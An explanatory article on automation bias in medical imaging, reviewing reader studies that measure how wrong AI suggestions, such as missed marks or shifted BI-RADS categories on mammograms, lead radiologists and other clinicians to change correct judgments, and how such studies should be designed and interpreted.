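# How wrong AI suggestions shift the judgments of expert readers

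## Expert readers, AI suggestions and the human check

Breast-screening services increasingly use AI software that analyses a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) and shows the radiologist its assessment. The radiologist still makes the decision, and safety depends largely on radiologists catching the software's mistakes. They catch many, but after seeing a wrong suggestion they also make errors they would not have made alone. Dermatologists and pathologists do the same. Experimenters have measured how often this happens by giving clinicians images with known answers and controlling what the AI display shows.

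AI software can fail to mark a small cancer on a screening mammogram, even one that appears as a faint mass with fine lines radiating from its edge, a pattern that radiologists call spiculated and treat as a warning sign. If the radiologist then reports the examination as normal instead of recalling the woman for further tests, probably nobody will look again until the next screening round. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a radiologist in a busy session sees that the software has found nothing, signs the report without another close look, and misses the mass. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which ten British screening readers examined a set of mammograms that included 14 cancers an AI product had failed to flag. The median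 reader found 71% of those cancers without the AI, and 39% six weeks later with the AI display on.

### What the reader does and what the screen shows

Radiologists call interpreting images "reading" and the person who does it a "reader". In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), readers had to mark the most suspicious lesion in each breast, if there was one, and give it a category and a level of suspicion. In routine screening, the decision is simply whether to recall the patient. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination. A reader can miss a cancer by not seeing the lesion or by seeing it and judging it harmless, and the report looks the same in both cases.

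The category comes from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 means a benign finding, and 3 means a probably benign finding, which usually leads to a repeat examination after some months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) normally lead to a biopsy. Changing a 5 to a 4 therefore makes little difference to the patient, but changing a 4 to a 2 cancels the biopsy. For this reason, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with residents (doctors in specialist training), groups 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, and counts any answer in the right group as correct.

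Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or a screening programme finds. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. A missed cancer is a false negative, and a false alarm is a false positive. The MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women in the Swedish screening programme to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. According to the figures in Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists in the ordinary arm recalled roughly 20 of every 1,000 women, of whom 5 had cancer and 15 did not. Slightly under 2 more per 1,000 had a cancer that surfaced between screening rounds. Finding 5 cancers out of not quite 7 gives a sensitivity of about 74%, and 15 false alarms among about 993 women without cancer give a specificity of 98.5%. With AI support, sensitivity was 80.5% and specificity was the same.

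So the software helped overall, but its wrong suggestions could still have done harm, because the average over all women combines many examinations on which the AI was right with a few on which it was wrong.

AI output takes several forms. Conti and colleagues report that in MASAI the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions, and the radiologists read the images first without the marks and then with them. Examinations with a score of 10 got two readers and all others got one, so a cancer with a low score also went without a second reader. The product in the experiment by Taib and colleagues scores regions from 0 to 100 and displays a prompt for scores of 10 or higher. The system in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) gives a positive or negative read for the whole examination,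 along with image markers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed readers a ready-made BI-RADS category.

An unmarked image is a suggestion too, because the reader knows that the software has analysed it. A missing mark or low score on an image with cancer is a false-negative suggestion, while a mark or high score on a healthy breast is a false-positive one. In screening, where more than 99 women in 100 have no cancer, an unmarked image is nearly always correct, and readers have many chances to learn this.

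### Anchoring, automation bias and good use of advice

Two ideas from psychology come up whenever people explain why a reader followed a wrong suggestion. The older is anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed that people often estimate a quantity by starting from some initial value and adjusting it, and that they typically adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants. The participants then had to say whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. A difference of 55 points between two worthless numbers thus left a difference of 20 points between the answers, and payment for accuracy did not reduce the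 effect. (Researchers who study advice-taking compute a related ratio, the weight of advice, for estimates that come from an adviser.)

People also anchor on their own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. For radiologists, the anchor may depend on when the AI score appears. In AI-first reading, the score is visible from the start and can become the anchor. In AI-second reading, the radiologist records a judgment before seeing the score, so that judgment is the more likely anchor. AI-second reading may therefore protect against wrong suggestions but make correct ones less useful.

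The concept of automation bias comes from research on cockpit computers. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divides the resulting errors into omissions and commissions. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it or against other available evidence. The unmarked cancer in the opening case can lead to an omission error, and a wrong BI-RADS category can lead to a commission error.

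One of the experiments in that report has the same structure as the later medical ones. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without the aid missed 0.18. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%.

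The students with the aid still scored higher overall, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 points on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to be the journal version of this experiment, reports that participants without the aid outperformed those with it. According to the figures in the NASA report, that is true of the events the aid got wrong but not of the total score.

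Anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice, but they are different concepts. Anchoring concerns how far a judgment moves away from a value, and it can affect a radiologist who has examined every part of the image. Automation bias concerns output replacing the person's own checking. The word "automation" may be too narrow, since Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that experts as well as novices show complacency, a lapse in monitoring when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

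Even an unbiased reader who takes good advice will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a radiologist has studied an image, puts the chance of cancer at 10%, and recalls anyone above 5%. Suppose also that the software marks 80% of cancers and leaves 90% of healthy examinations unmarked, and that its errors are independent of hers. If it marks nothing on this image, Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of 1 to 9 by 0.2/0.9, which lowers the chance of cancer to about 2.4%, and she is right not to recall. Roughly one in 41 such women has cancer, and in her case the wrong suggestion has turned a recall into a miss even though the radiologist reasoned correctly. A radiologist who never let an unmarked image lower her suspicion would recall more healthy women. Parasuraman and Riley call this fault disuse, and they call the opposite fault, overreliance on automation, misuse.

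Readers often seem to use AI output sensibly. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by J. Gommers and colleagues, 12 radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and distinguished these from the rest more accurately with AI than without. With AI, they also spent more time on regions that contained lesions, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*. The trade site DOTmed reported that low scores appeared to reassure them and let them move on faster. This saves time when the score is right, but can lead them to miss a cancer when it is wrong.

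It is therefore hard to infer the cause of an error from a single wrong answer. The radiologist who reports the unmarked mammogram as normal might have missed the mass even without AI. She might have noticed the radiating lines but been less suspicious because of the low score, which would be anchoring. She could have skipped the close look because the software had found nothing, which would be automation bias, or she could have weighed the software's record properly and been unlucky. Her report would read "normal" in every case. Conti and colleagues give an example of anchoring and one of automation bias in the same table, and in both a radiologist fails to report a cancer as suspicious after the AI fails to flag it. The examples differ in their account of the radiologist's thinking, which no hospital record contains.

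*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* classifies an answer as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This also counts residents who would have given the same wrong answer without AI. Comparing many readings with and without AI can show how many of the errors would have happened anyway. Separating anchoring from automation bias in the remaining errors requires evidence beyond error counts, such as eye tracking or a record of the reader's first judgment.

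### What multiplying two error rates assumes

A hospital that relies on human review needs to know how often an error gets past both the AI and the reviewer. Say that the AI errs in 5% of cases and that a reviewer working alone misses 10%. Multiplying gives 0.5%, or 5 cases in 1,000, ten times better than the AI without review. The general rule, though, is

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the AI is wrong).

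The last factor is the conditional error probability, the chance that the reviewer errs when the AI has erred. The 10% is the reviewer's average error rate over all cases, most of which the AI gets right. The two are equal only if the errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer errs equally often whether or not the AI has erred. In a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies describe the hope that human and AI will catch each other's errors and note that recent studies cast doubt on it.

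The AI's and the reviewer's errors may not be independent, because some cases, such as a faint lesion in dense tissue, are hard for both. The following example uses invented numbers but keeps the overall error rates above, 5% and 10%. We assume the reviewer never sees the AI's output.

| Cases | Number | AI wrong | Reviewer alone wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
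| Hard | 200 | 40 | 80 | 16 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | about 16 |

Within each row, the AI's and the reviewer's failures are independent. The reviewer misses 40% of hard cases, and so misses 16 of the 40 hard cases that the AI got wrong. Across all cases, the failures are far from independent, even though neither the AI nor the reviewer influenced the other. About 16 errors get past both, compared with 5 if the failures were independent, and the conditional error probability is 33% instead of 10%.

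The suggestion itself can also change the reader's judgment. Of the 50 AI errors in the table, the reviewer would have caught about 34 alone. If seeing the AI's output makes the reviewer give up half of those 34 correct answers, another 17 errors get through, for a total of about 33 out of 50, and the conditional error probability rises to about two thirds. The flight task shows this influence almost in isolation. Students missed only 3% of the six unannounced events without the aid, so the events were not hard, but they missed 41% with it.

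Hiding the AI's output until the reviewer has recorded a final answer removes the influence of the suggestion, but it doesn't help with cases that are hard for both the AI and the reviewer. Training the reviewer more on faint lesions might reduce that shared difficulty without making a wrong suggestion any less persuasive. Engineers who estimate human error rates in places such as nuclear plants account for both problems with "dependence levels", which raise the probability of failure on a second task after a first has failed. Tversky and Kahneman point out that several sources of information predict better when they are independent than when they are redundant, yet people feel surer when the sources are redundant. A radiologist who agrees with the AI after seeing its output may therefore feel more certain, even though that agreement is a weaker check than an independent reading.

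In reader studies, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with known answers. The experimenters keep the images the same and change what the AI display shows, so they can isolate the influence of the suggestion from the difficulty of the case. Because they choose the cases, these studies don't measure how often humans and AI have difficulty with the same cases in ordinary work. In some studies the experimenters also plant the AI's errors, and may put them on mammograms that no real system would have got wrong.

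## How a reader study measures the effect of a wrong suggestion

Suppose a group of radiologists read a set of mammograms without AI and later read the same set with it, which gives 1,000 pairs of readings. In 200 of the pairs, the AI's suggestion is wrong. The invented counts below show how the radiologists' answers changed.

| AI suggestion | Unaided answer | Pairs | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
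|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Correct | Right | 680 | 680 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 120 | 72 | 48 |

The radiologists made 170 errors alone and 163 with the AI, so the overall error rate shows a slight benefit and hides the harm. Five other rates bring it out:

- N is the unaided error rate on the cases that the AI gets wrong: 50 of 200, or 25%.
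- W is the error rate on those same cases when readers see the wrong suggestion: 115 of 200, or 57.5%.
- C is the error rate when readers see a correct suggestion: 48 of 800, or 6%.
- r is the reversal rate, the share of right unaided answers that a wrong suggestion turns into errors: 70 of 150, or 47%.
- s is the share of unaided errors that a wrong suggestion happens to correct: 5 of 50, or 10%.

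If the AI made the errors itself, in ordinary work, W is the conditional error probability that a hospital needs to know.

Readers who see a wrong suggestion can end up wrong in two ways. Some would have been right alone and give that answer up, which accounts for a share (1 − N)r of the readings. Others would have been wrong alone and stay wrong, which accounts for N(1 − s). So

W = (1 − N)r + N(1 − s),

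and subtracting N from both sides gives

W − N = (1 − N)r − Ns.

In the table, the reversals add 35 points to the error rate and the lucky corrections take off 2.5, for a net increase of 32.5 points. Dividing by 1 − N gives

(W − N)/(1 − N) = r − sN/(1 − N).

When s is zero, the left side equals r. Otherwise it is a lower bound on r. Here the bound is 43%, and r is 47%. The bound is useful because many studies report only average error rates, not which answers changed.

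With yes-or-no answers, s should be small, since a wrong suggestion agrees with every wrong unaided answer. It can be larger on a scale with several categories. For example, a radiologist who would have rated a suspicious lesion as category 2, when the correct category is 4, might see the AI's wrong suggestion of 5 and settle on 4. An AI mark in the wrong place can also make her look again and find the cancer elsewhere in the image.

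Some studies have no unaided readings, so they can only compare W with C. In the table, W − C is 51.5 points, but the wrong suggestions raised the error rate by only 32.5 points. Another 9 points come from the correct suggestions, which cut the error rate on their 800 cases from 15% to 6%. The remaining 10 points arise because the AI's errors fell on harder cases, where the radiologists' unaided error rate was 25% instead of 15%. Assigning the wrong suggestions to cases at random would remove the difference in difficulty but not the benefit of correct suggestions, so W − C would still overstate the harm. The mammography experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues has this problem because it has no unaided readings.

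### Where the wrong suggestions come from

Experimenters can make up the AI's errors or use natural ones, which an AI system actually made. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used natural errors because they wanted to see how people respond to realistic errors and worried that made-up predictions could bias the results. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Their AI was trained on one collection of breast-cancer images and also analysed images from two others. It did very well on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

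Natural errors tend to fall on cases that are also hard for people, so N is realistic. Planted errors can fall on any case, so experimenters can show the same image with a correct suggestion to half of the readers and with a wrong one to the other half. W and C then come from the same images, but W still depends on which images the experimenters picked. With a reversal rate r of 47% and no lucky corrections, W would be 49% on easy images with an N of 5%, and 68% on hard images with an N of 40%. To estimate how often a reviewer fails after a real AI failure, it is safer to take r from planted errors and N from cases that an AI got wrong. This assumes that r is about the same on both kinds of case.

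That may not hold, because some errors are easier to dismiss than others. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis with a systematic review of 74 studies, cites an experiment by Moberg in which detection software caused no automation bias. Moberg attributed this to the software's false marks, which observers could easily disregard because they generally differed from the false alarms observers raised themselves. A planted error that no real system would make could be just as easy to disregard, which would make r too low. Planting the most plausible wrong answer could make r too high.

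Experimenters who plant errors often use a sham AI, writing all the suggestions themselves and presenting them as a system's output. Sánchez notes that such a study measures how people respond to purported advice, not to a deployed tool. A sham can easily leave out the information about reliability that a real system's output carries. If a system typically reports 62% confidence when it is wrong and 95% when it is right, readers can learn to discount the low figures, but they can't do this when they see only a category.

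Researchers who use a working AI have less control over how often it errs. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a system that had performed well on its test images but poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. The system was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations in the study. The 94 participants, all radiographers or radiography students, each read only three examinations, so they saw just over one wrong diagnosis on average.

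A share of 9 wrong suggestions in 21 is far higher than any screening service would accept, but a study with a realistic share would need too many readings. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and the AI leaves one cancer in five unmarked, a radiologist comes across one unmarked cancer per 1,000 examinations. Measuring r on 20 of them would take 20,000 readings per radiologist. Experimenters therefore raise the share of wrong suggestions, which may make readers more suspicious. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, participants' trust in the AI fell between the beginning and the end. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* says it is known that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, and Goddard reports that people sometimes perform better with a less reliable aid because they are less complacent. An r measured with 30% or 40% wrong suggestions is therefore probably lower than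 it would be in a service where the AI is nearly always right. Some experimenters try to build trust first. According to Sánchez, the first 10 suggestions from the sham AI that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues used were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

### How the unaided answer is obtained

The unaided error rate N can come from a separate group of readers who never see the AI. These readers cannot remember the images from an earlier session, but they may be more or less skilled than the group with AI, and the comparison gives only the lower bound on r. If the same people read the same cases with and without the AI, differences in skill between groups no longer affect the result, and the experimenters can measure r and s directly by counting the answers that changed.

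The readers may then remember the images, so experimenters leave a gap between the sessions. The gap was two weeks in the pathology experiment and six in the British mammography study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues. If the gap is too short, readers can repeat their earlier answers from memory, which makes the AI look less influential than it is.

Even a long gap between sessions does not make readers consistent. A radiologist who reads a borderline image twice without AI will sometimes give two different answers, and a count of right answers that turned wrong includes these changes. If 10% of the 150 right answers in the table would have turned wrong anyway, the suggestion did not cause 15 of the 70 reversals. Inconsistency also turns wrong answers into right ones, so it largely cancels out in W − N, but it inflates both r and s when experimenters count them from pairs. Experimenters could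 correct for this by having some readers do both sessions without AI.

The order of the sessions can also affect the results. Rosbach and colleagues had everyone work unaided first, so some of the improvement they found in the AI session could come from practice. Having half of the participants start with the AI would balance this out.

AI-second reading needs no gap between sessions, because the reader gives both answers in one sitting. Rainey and colleagues used this design and call a change of answer "decision switching". Their participants judged each image, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI and were asked whether it had changed their mind. Later they saw the AI's diagnosis and were asked the same question. Inconsistency between sessions cannot inflate r in this design. But readers may anchor on the answer they have just recorded, so r could be lower than in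 a clinic that uses AI-first reading.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of when readers see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs, with help from a working AI that gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists had this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

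The AI-first group's final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings, and the AI-second group's matched on 89%. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent and both the AI and the radiologists marked them as absent. The difference was larger among flagged findings, of which the AI-first group reported 71% as present and the AI-second group 65%. This gap came mostly from findings that did not require immediate care. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

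AI-first readers reported 20% of the findings just below the 60% flagging threshold and 48% of those just above it, an increase of 28 points. In the AI-second group, the share rose 15 points, from 25% to 40%. That group revised only 70 of its 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that disagreed with the AI, so most of its increase must reflect differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the two increases is a rough estimate of what the flag added when readers saw it from the start.

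To check whether seeing the AI first also led to more errors, Fogliato and colleagues looked at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. They took the true answer from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, which is most reliable for such findings. Where the AI was wrong, the AI-first group erred on 38% of these findings and the AI-second group on 34%. The standard errors were 2 and 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Where the AI was right, the error rates were 4% and 6%.

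The experiment had no purely unaided group, but the AI-second readers revised so little that their final answers can roughly stand in for unaided ones, unless their few revisions were concentrated on these findings. N is then about 34%, W for the AI-first group is 38%, and the lower bound on r is only 4/66, or 6%. Comparing W with C in the AI-first group would have overstated the effect of wrong output on the error rate as 34 points. Of those, 28 come from the difficulty of the findings that the AI got wrong, 2 from the benefit of correct output, and 4 from the wrong output.

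An r of 6% is low, and it may not carry over to other settings. The radiologists had to go through a long list of findings one at a time, and they knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers had also chosen images on which other radiologists disagreed. The experiment does suggest that AI-second reading reduces the influence of wrong suggestions by reducing the influence of all suggestions. The AI-second group found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. The AI-second group was no slower, with a median of 139 seconds per image compared with 152.

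### Negative consultations and their denominators

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias*, the journal version of the review in the thesis, that research on clinical decision support often overlooks the new errors these systems can introduce. One way to measure these errors is to count "negative consultations", in which a clinician has the right answer before consulting the system and a wrong one afterwards. Goddard considers this the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes clinicians who already had the wrong answer.

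Four studies in the review reported negative consultations in 6% to 11% of all cases, including those in which the system's advice was good. In Berner's study, for example, clinicians switched from a right to a wrong answer in 21 of 272 cases, or 8%. Rosbach and colleagues likewise divide their 38 reversals by all 560 readings with AI and describe the resulting 7% as in line with the earlier range.

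The table at the start of this section also gives 7%, because 70 of the 1,000 readings are negative consultations. Only 200 readings came with a wrong suggestion, and the same 70 are 35% of those. In 150 of the 200, the radiologist began with a right answer that the AI could overturn, so the reversal rate is 70 of 150, or 47%. If the AI had been wrong half as often and the radiologists had been just as easily misled, the 7% would have fallen to 3.5%, while the 35% and the 47% would have stayed the same. A rate per reading therefore depends on both how often the AI errs and how often people follow it.

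Goddard does not give the numbers needed to calculate r for most of the four studies, but Westbrook's study allows a partial calculation. The system raised the share of questions clinicians answered correctly from 29% to 50%, but in 7% of cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one. They therefore lost roughly a quarter of their initial right answers (7 out of 29). The reversal rate on wrong advice alone could be higher, since clinicians presumably received good advice on some of the questions they had first answered correctly.

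Another widely quoted figure is that wrong advice increases the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a later review, but the calculation is in Goddard's thesis, which pools four experiments. In three of them, doctors interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's reading. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in medication orders that were either computer-generated or handwritten, which hardly tests the effect of advice. Participants were wrong in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with erroneous computer output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. Weighting the four studies gives a risk ratio of 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44.

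The 26% is a relative increase from N to W, and its denominator contains only cases with wrong output. The absolute increase is about 12 points, and the lower bound on r is 12/58, or about 20%. The ratio is small partly because the participants made so many errors without the computer. If reviewers with an unaided error rate of 10% also gave up 20% of their right answers, W would be 28%, nearly three times N. Multiplying their 10% by 1.26 would give only 12.6%.

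## Wrong BI-RADS categories in mammography

Sánchez thinks the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of automation bias among radiologists. The 27 participants read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a sham system that they believed was a newly developed AI product. The system suggested a wrong BI-RADS category for 12 of the mammograms.

The researchers divided the radiologists by experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and average experience with mammograms.

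| Group | Readers | Mean experience | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Weighting the groups by size gives an error rate of 73% after wrong suggestions (W) and 19% after correct ones (C). Most of the readers were close to beginners, since even the middle group had only about a year of mammography behind it. The figure for the very experienced group comes from five people. (The percentages in the last column correspond exactly to 24 of 121, 30 of 121 and 25 of 55 readings, so the analysis seems to have used only 11 of the 12 wrong suggestions.)

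A wrong category can be too high, which leads to unnecessary follow-up and biopsies, or too low, which can leave a cancer untreated. The percentages in the table combine both kinds of error. Dratsch and colleagues gave each reader a score for "degree of bias". When the suggested category was too high, the mean score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for very experienced readers. Their abstract reports a difference by experience only for suggestions that were too high.

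### What the percentages leave open

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no readings without AI. Each reader's accuracy with correct suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones come from different mammograms, and nobody knows how many of the mammograms with wrong suggestions the readers would have misjudged alone. If both groups would have misjudged half of them, the wrong suggestions added about 30 percentage points to the inexperienced group's error rate but fewer than 5 to the very experienced group's. If the very experienced readers would have misjudged only a fifth, the suggestions added about 35 points to their error rate.

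The three groups were almost equally accurate after correct suggestions, which is odd given that their experience ranged from five months to nearly 11 years. The inexperienced readers would probably have done much worse without those suggestions. If so, part of the 60-point gap between their accuracy after correct and wrong suggestions is the benefit of good advice. Their low accuracy after wrong suggestions could also reflect weaker skills, not only a greater willingness to follow the AI, so the table can't show how much experience itself protects against bad advice.

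Only the exact BI-RADS category counted as correct. Even when the AI suggested the correct category, readers chose a different one about one time in five, so they weren't just copying the AI. Some of the errors after wrong suggestions weren't copies either. If the AI suggested 4 for a mammogram whose correct category was 2, a radiologist who chose 3 would still be counted as wrong, even though 3 is closer to the correct category than the suggestion was.

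Many category errors, such as a 5 in place of a 4, also make little difference to the patient. The 73% includes both these errors and those that add or cancel a biopsy, so the share of readings that would have led to the wrong care is probably lower.

The 10 correct suggestions at the start probably made readers trust the system more, and the 12 wrong ones among the next 40 probably made them trust it less. It is hard to say which effect was stronger without a version of the experiment that omits the first 10 cases.

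The inexperienced readers, at least, do not seem to have become very suspicious of the AI, which was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they gave its accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at assigning categories a 2. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence in their own judgments may make such readers more vulnerable to wrong suggestions. That is plausible, but these readers also had the least skill, and the experiment did not vary confidence separately from skill.

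### Suggestions that are one category off

A later experiment included the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists at one centre read the same 200 examinations three times, first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps that highlighted parts of the image. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that half of the examinations showed cancer and that at least a month passed between sessions. The researchers used real AI output but shifted the suggested category by one step on 30% of the examinations, without telling the readers.

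In the session without heatmaps, the radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 65 of 180 AI-first readings (36.1%). In 61 of 180 AI-second readings (33.9%), they changed a correct first answer to the altered suggestion.

The second figure's denominator is too large for a reversal rate, which should count only readings with a correct first answer. The AI suggestions were altered on 30% of the 200 examinations, or 60, so the six radiologists produced 360 readings of them, which matches the two groups of 180. The AI-second group must therefore include readings in which the first answer was already wrong, unless the radiologists made no errors in 180 first readings. Their unaided accuracy was 86.2% on the examinations with unaltered suggestions. If they did equally well on the altered ones, about 155 of the 180 first answers were correct, and the 61 changes amount to 39% of those.

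The AI-first figure has a different weakness, because it can include readers who would have chosen the same wrong category unaided. AuntMinnieEurope does not report how many chose it in the unaided session. The two figures measure different things, so their closeness is weak evidence about which order is safer. Still, they offer no sign that recording a first answer protected the radiologists much. AuntMinnieEurope suggests an initial unaided reading as part of a safer workflow, but that recommendation needs support from other evidence.

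By contrast, the dog X-ray readers who saw the AI's answers after giving their own rarely changed an answer, even when they disagreed with the AI. The type of answer may explain part of the difference. A radiologist can compromise with the AI by moving from category 3 to category 4, but a reader who must mark a finding as present or absent has no intermediate option.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) gives a third rate, from ten residents who read mammograms first alone and then with AI. According to the summary in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the AI changed the final category in 9.7% of readings. That figure covers all readings, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the resident, so it can't be compared with the 33.9%. The AI changed the residents'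 confidence in 19.2% of readings, mostly upward. When only their confidence changed, the residents attributed the change to trust in the AI rather than a second look at the finding 83.4% of the time.

Experience again made some difference in the study by Pesapane and colleagues. The counts below for the least and most experienced pairs of radiologists are calculated from percentages in AuntMinnieEurope, and those for the middle pair are calculated by subtraction.

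| Experience | AI-first: followed the wrong suggestion | AI-second: gave up a right answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Medium | 22 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| High | 18 of 60 | 17 of 60 |

Each row has only two radiologists, so one who was unusually trusting could produce most of the difference between rows. But the trend across rows is in the same direction as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

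Shifting a category by one step produces a plausible error but not always a serious one. Half the cases in the set were cancers, so many of the AI's original categories were presumably 4 or 5, and changing a 4 to a 5, or a 5 to a 4, still leads to a biopsy. If the AI's original category was already wrong by one step, the shift could have corrected it. The 36% therefore probably overstates how often a reader would have made a decision that harmed the patient.

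### Did the heatmaps help?

In the third session, radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 32 of 180 AI-first readings and gave up a correct answer for it in 31 of 180 AI-second readings. Both rates had roughly halved. The least experienced pair improved most, following the altered suggestion in 12 of 60 AI-first readings, down from 25. The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM, and a radiologist can see from their colours whether the AI was responding to a lesion or to something irrelevant.

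The size of the improvement is uncertain. The raw counts give odds ratios of 0.38 and 0.41, where 1 would mean no change. The researchers' statistical models, which adjust for other factors, give 0.56 and 0.61, with confidence intervals that exclude the raw values. The change is large either way, but it may not be due to the heatmaps.

Every radiologist used the heatmaps in the third and last session, after reading the same 200 examinations twice and seeing 60 altered suggestions in the second session. Pesapane and colleagues ran the study between March and June 2024, according to its index entry, so the two gaps between sessions averaged less than two months. Some radiologists may have remembered individual images, but it seems more likely that they had learned the AI's category was often slightly wrong. A reader who has learned that will follow the AI less in the next session, with or without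 heatmaps.

On the examinations with unaltered suggestions, accuracy rose from 86.2% in the first session to 90.1% in the third. This is not clear evidence against growing distrust, because practice, rather than continued benefit from the AI, could have raised accuracy by the third reading, and the comparison leaves out the session with AI alone.

Balancing the order of the two AI sessions would have distinguished between the two explanations. The existing data could also help. If radiologists followed fewer altered suggestions at the end of the second session than at its start, they were learning before they saw any heatmap.

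Another problem arises if the heatmaps still showed the AI's original analysis after the researchers changed its category. Suppose the AI found a suspicious mass and proposed a 4, which the researchers changed to a 3. The mass would still be brightly coloured on the heatmap, giving the radiologist a clue that the category was too low. When an AI really misses a mass, the radiologist gets no such clue, because the heatmap is likely to leave the mass uncoloured or highlight something else. Heatmaps could therefore protect radiologists against planted errors much better than against natural ones.

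Readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues still did badly after wrong suggestions, although their display included a heatmap that could be switched off (pictured in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* notes that explanations can even strengthen unwarranted trust.

### From the category to the patient's care

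The same paper, published in October 2026, reports an experiment that scored the BI-RADS category and the patient's management separately. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented cases, which a language model had written as text reports and two breast radiologists had checked. Each case came with a risk of cancer attributed to an AI and a short interpretation. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and one of four next steps, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening. Each case had two versions, one with a risk estimate that fit the case and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

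| Residents | Estimate | Right category group | Right management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (years 1–3) | Correct | 57.3% | 77.3% |
| Early-stage (years 1–3) | Wrong | 38.7% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | Correct | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Advanced (years 4–5) | Wrong | 85.3% | 89.3% |

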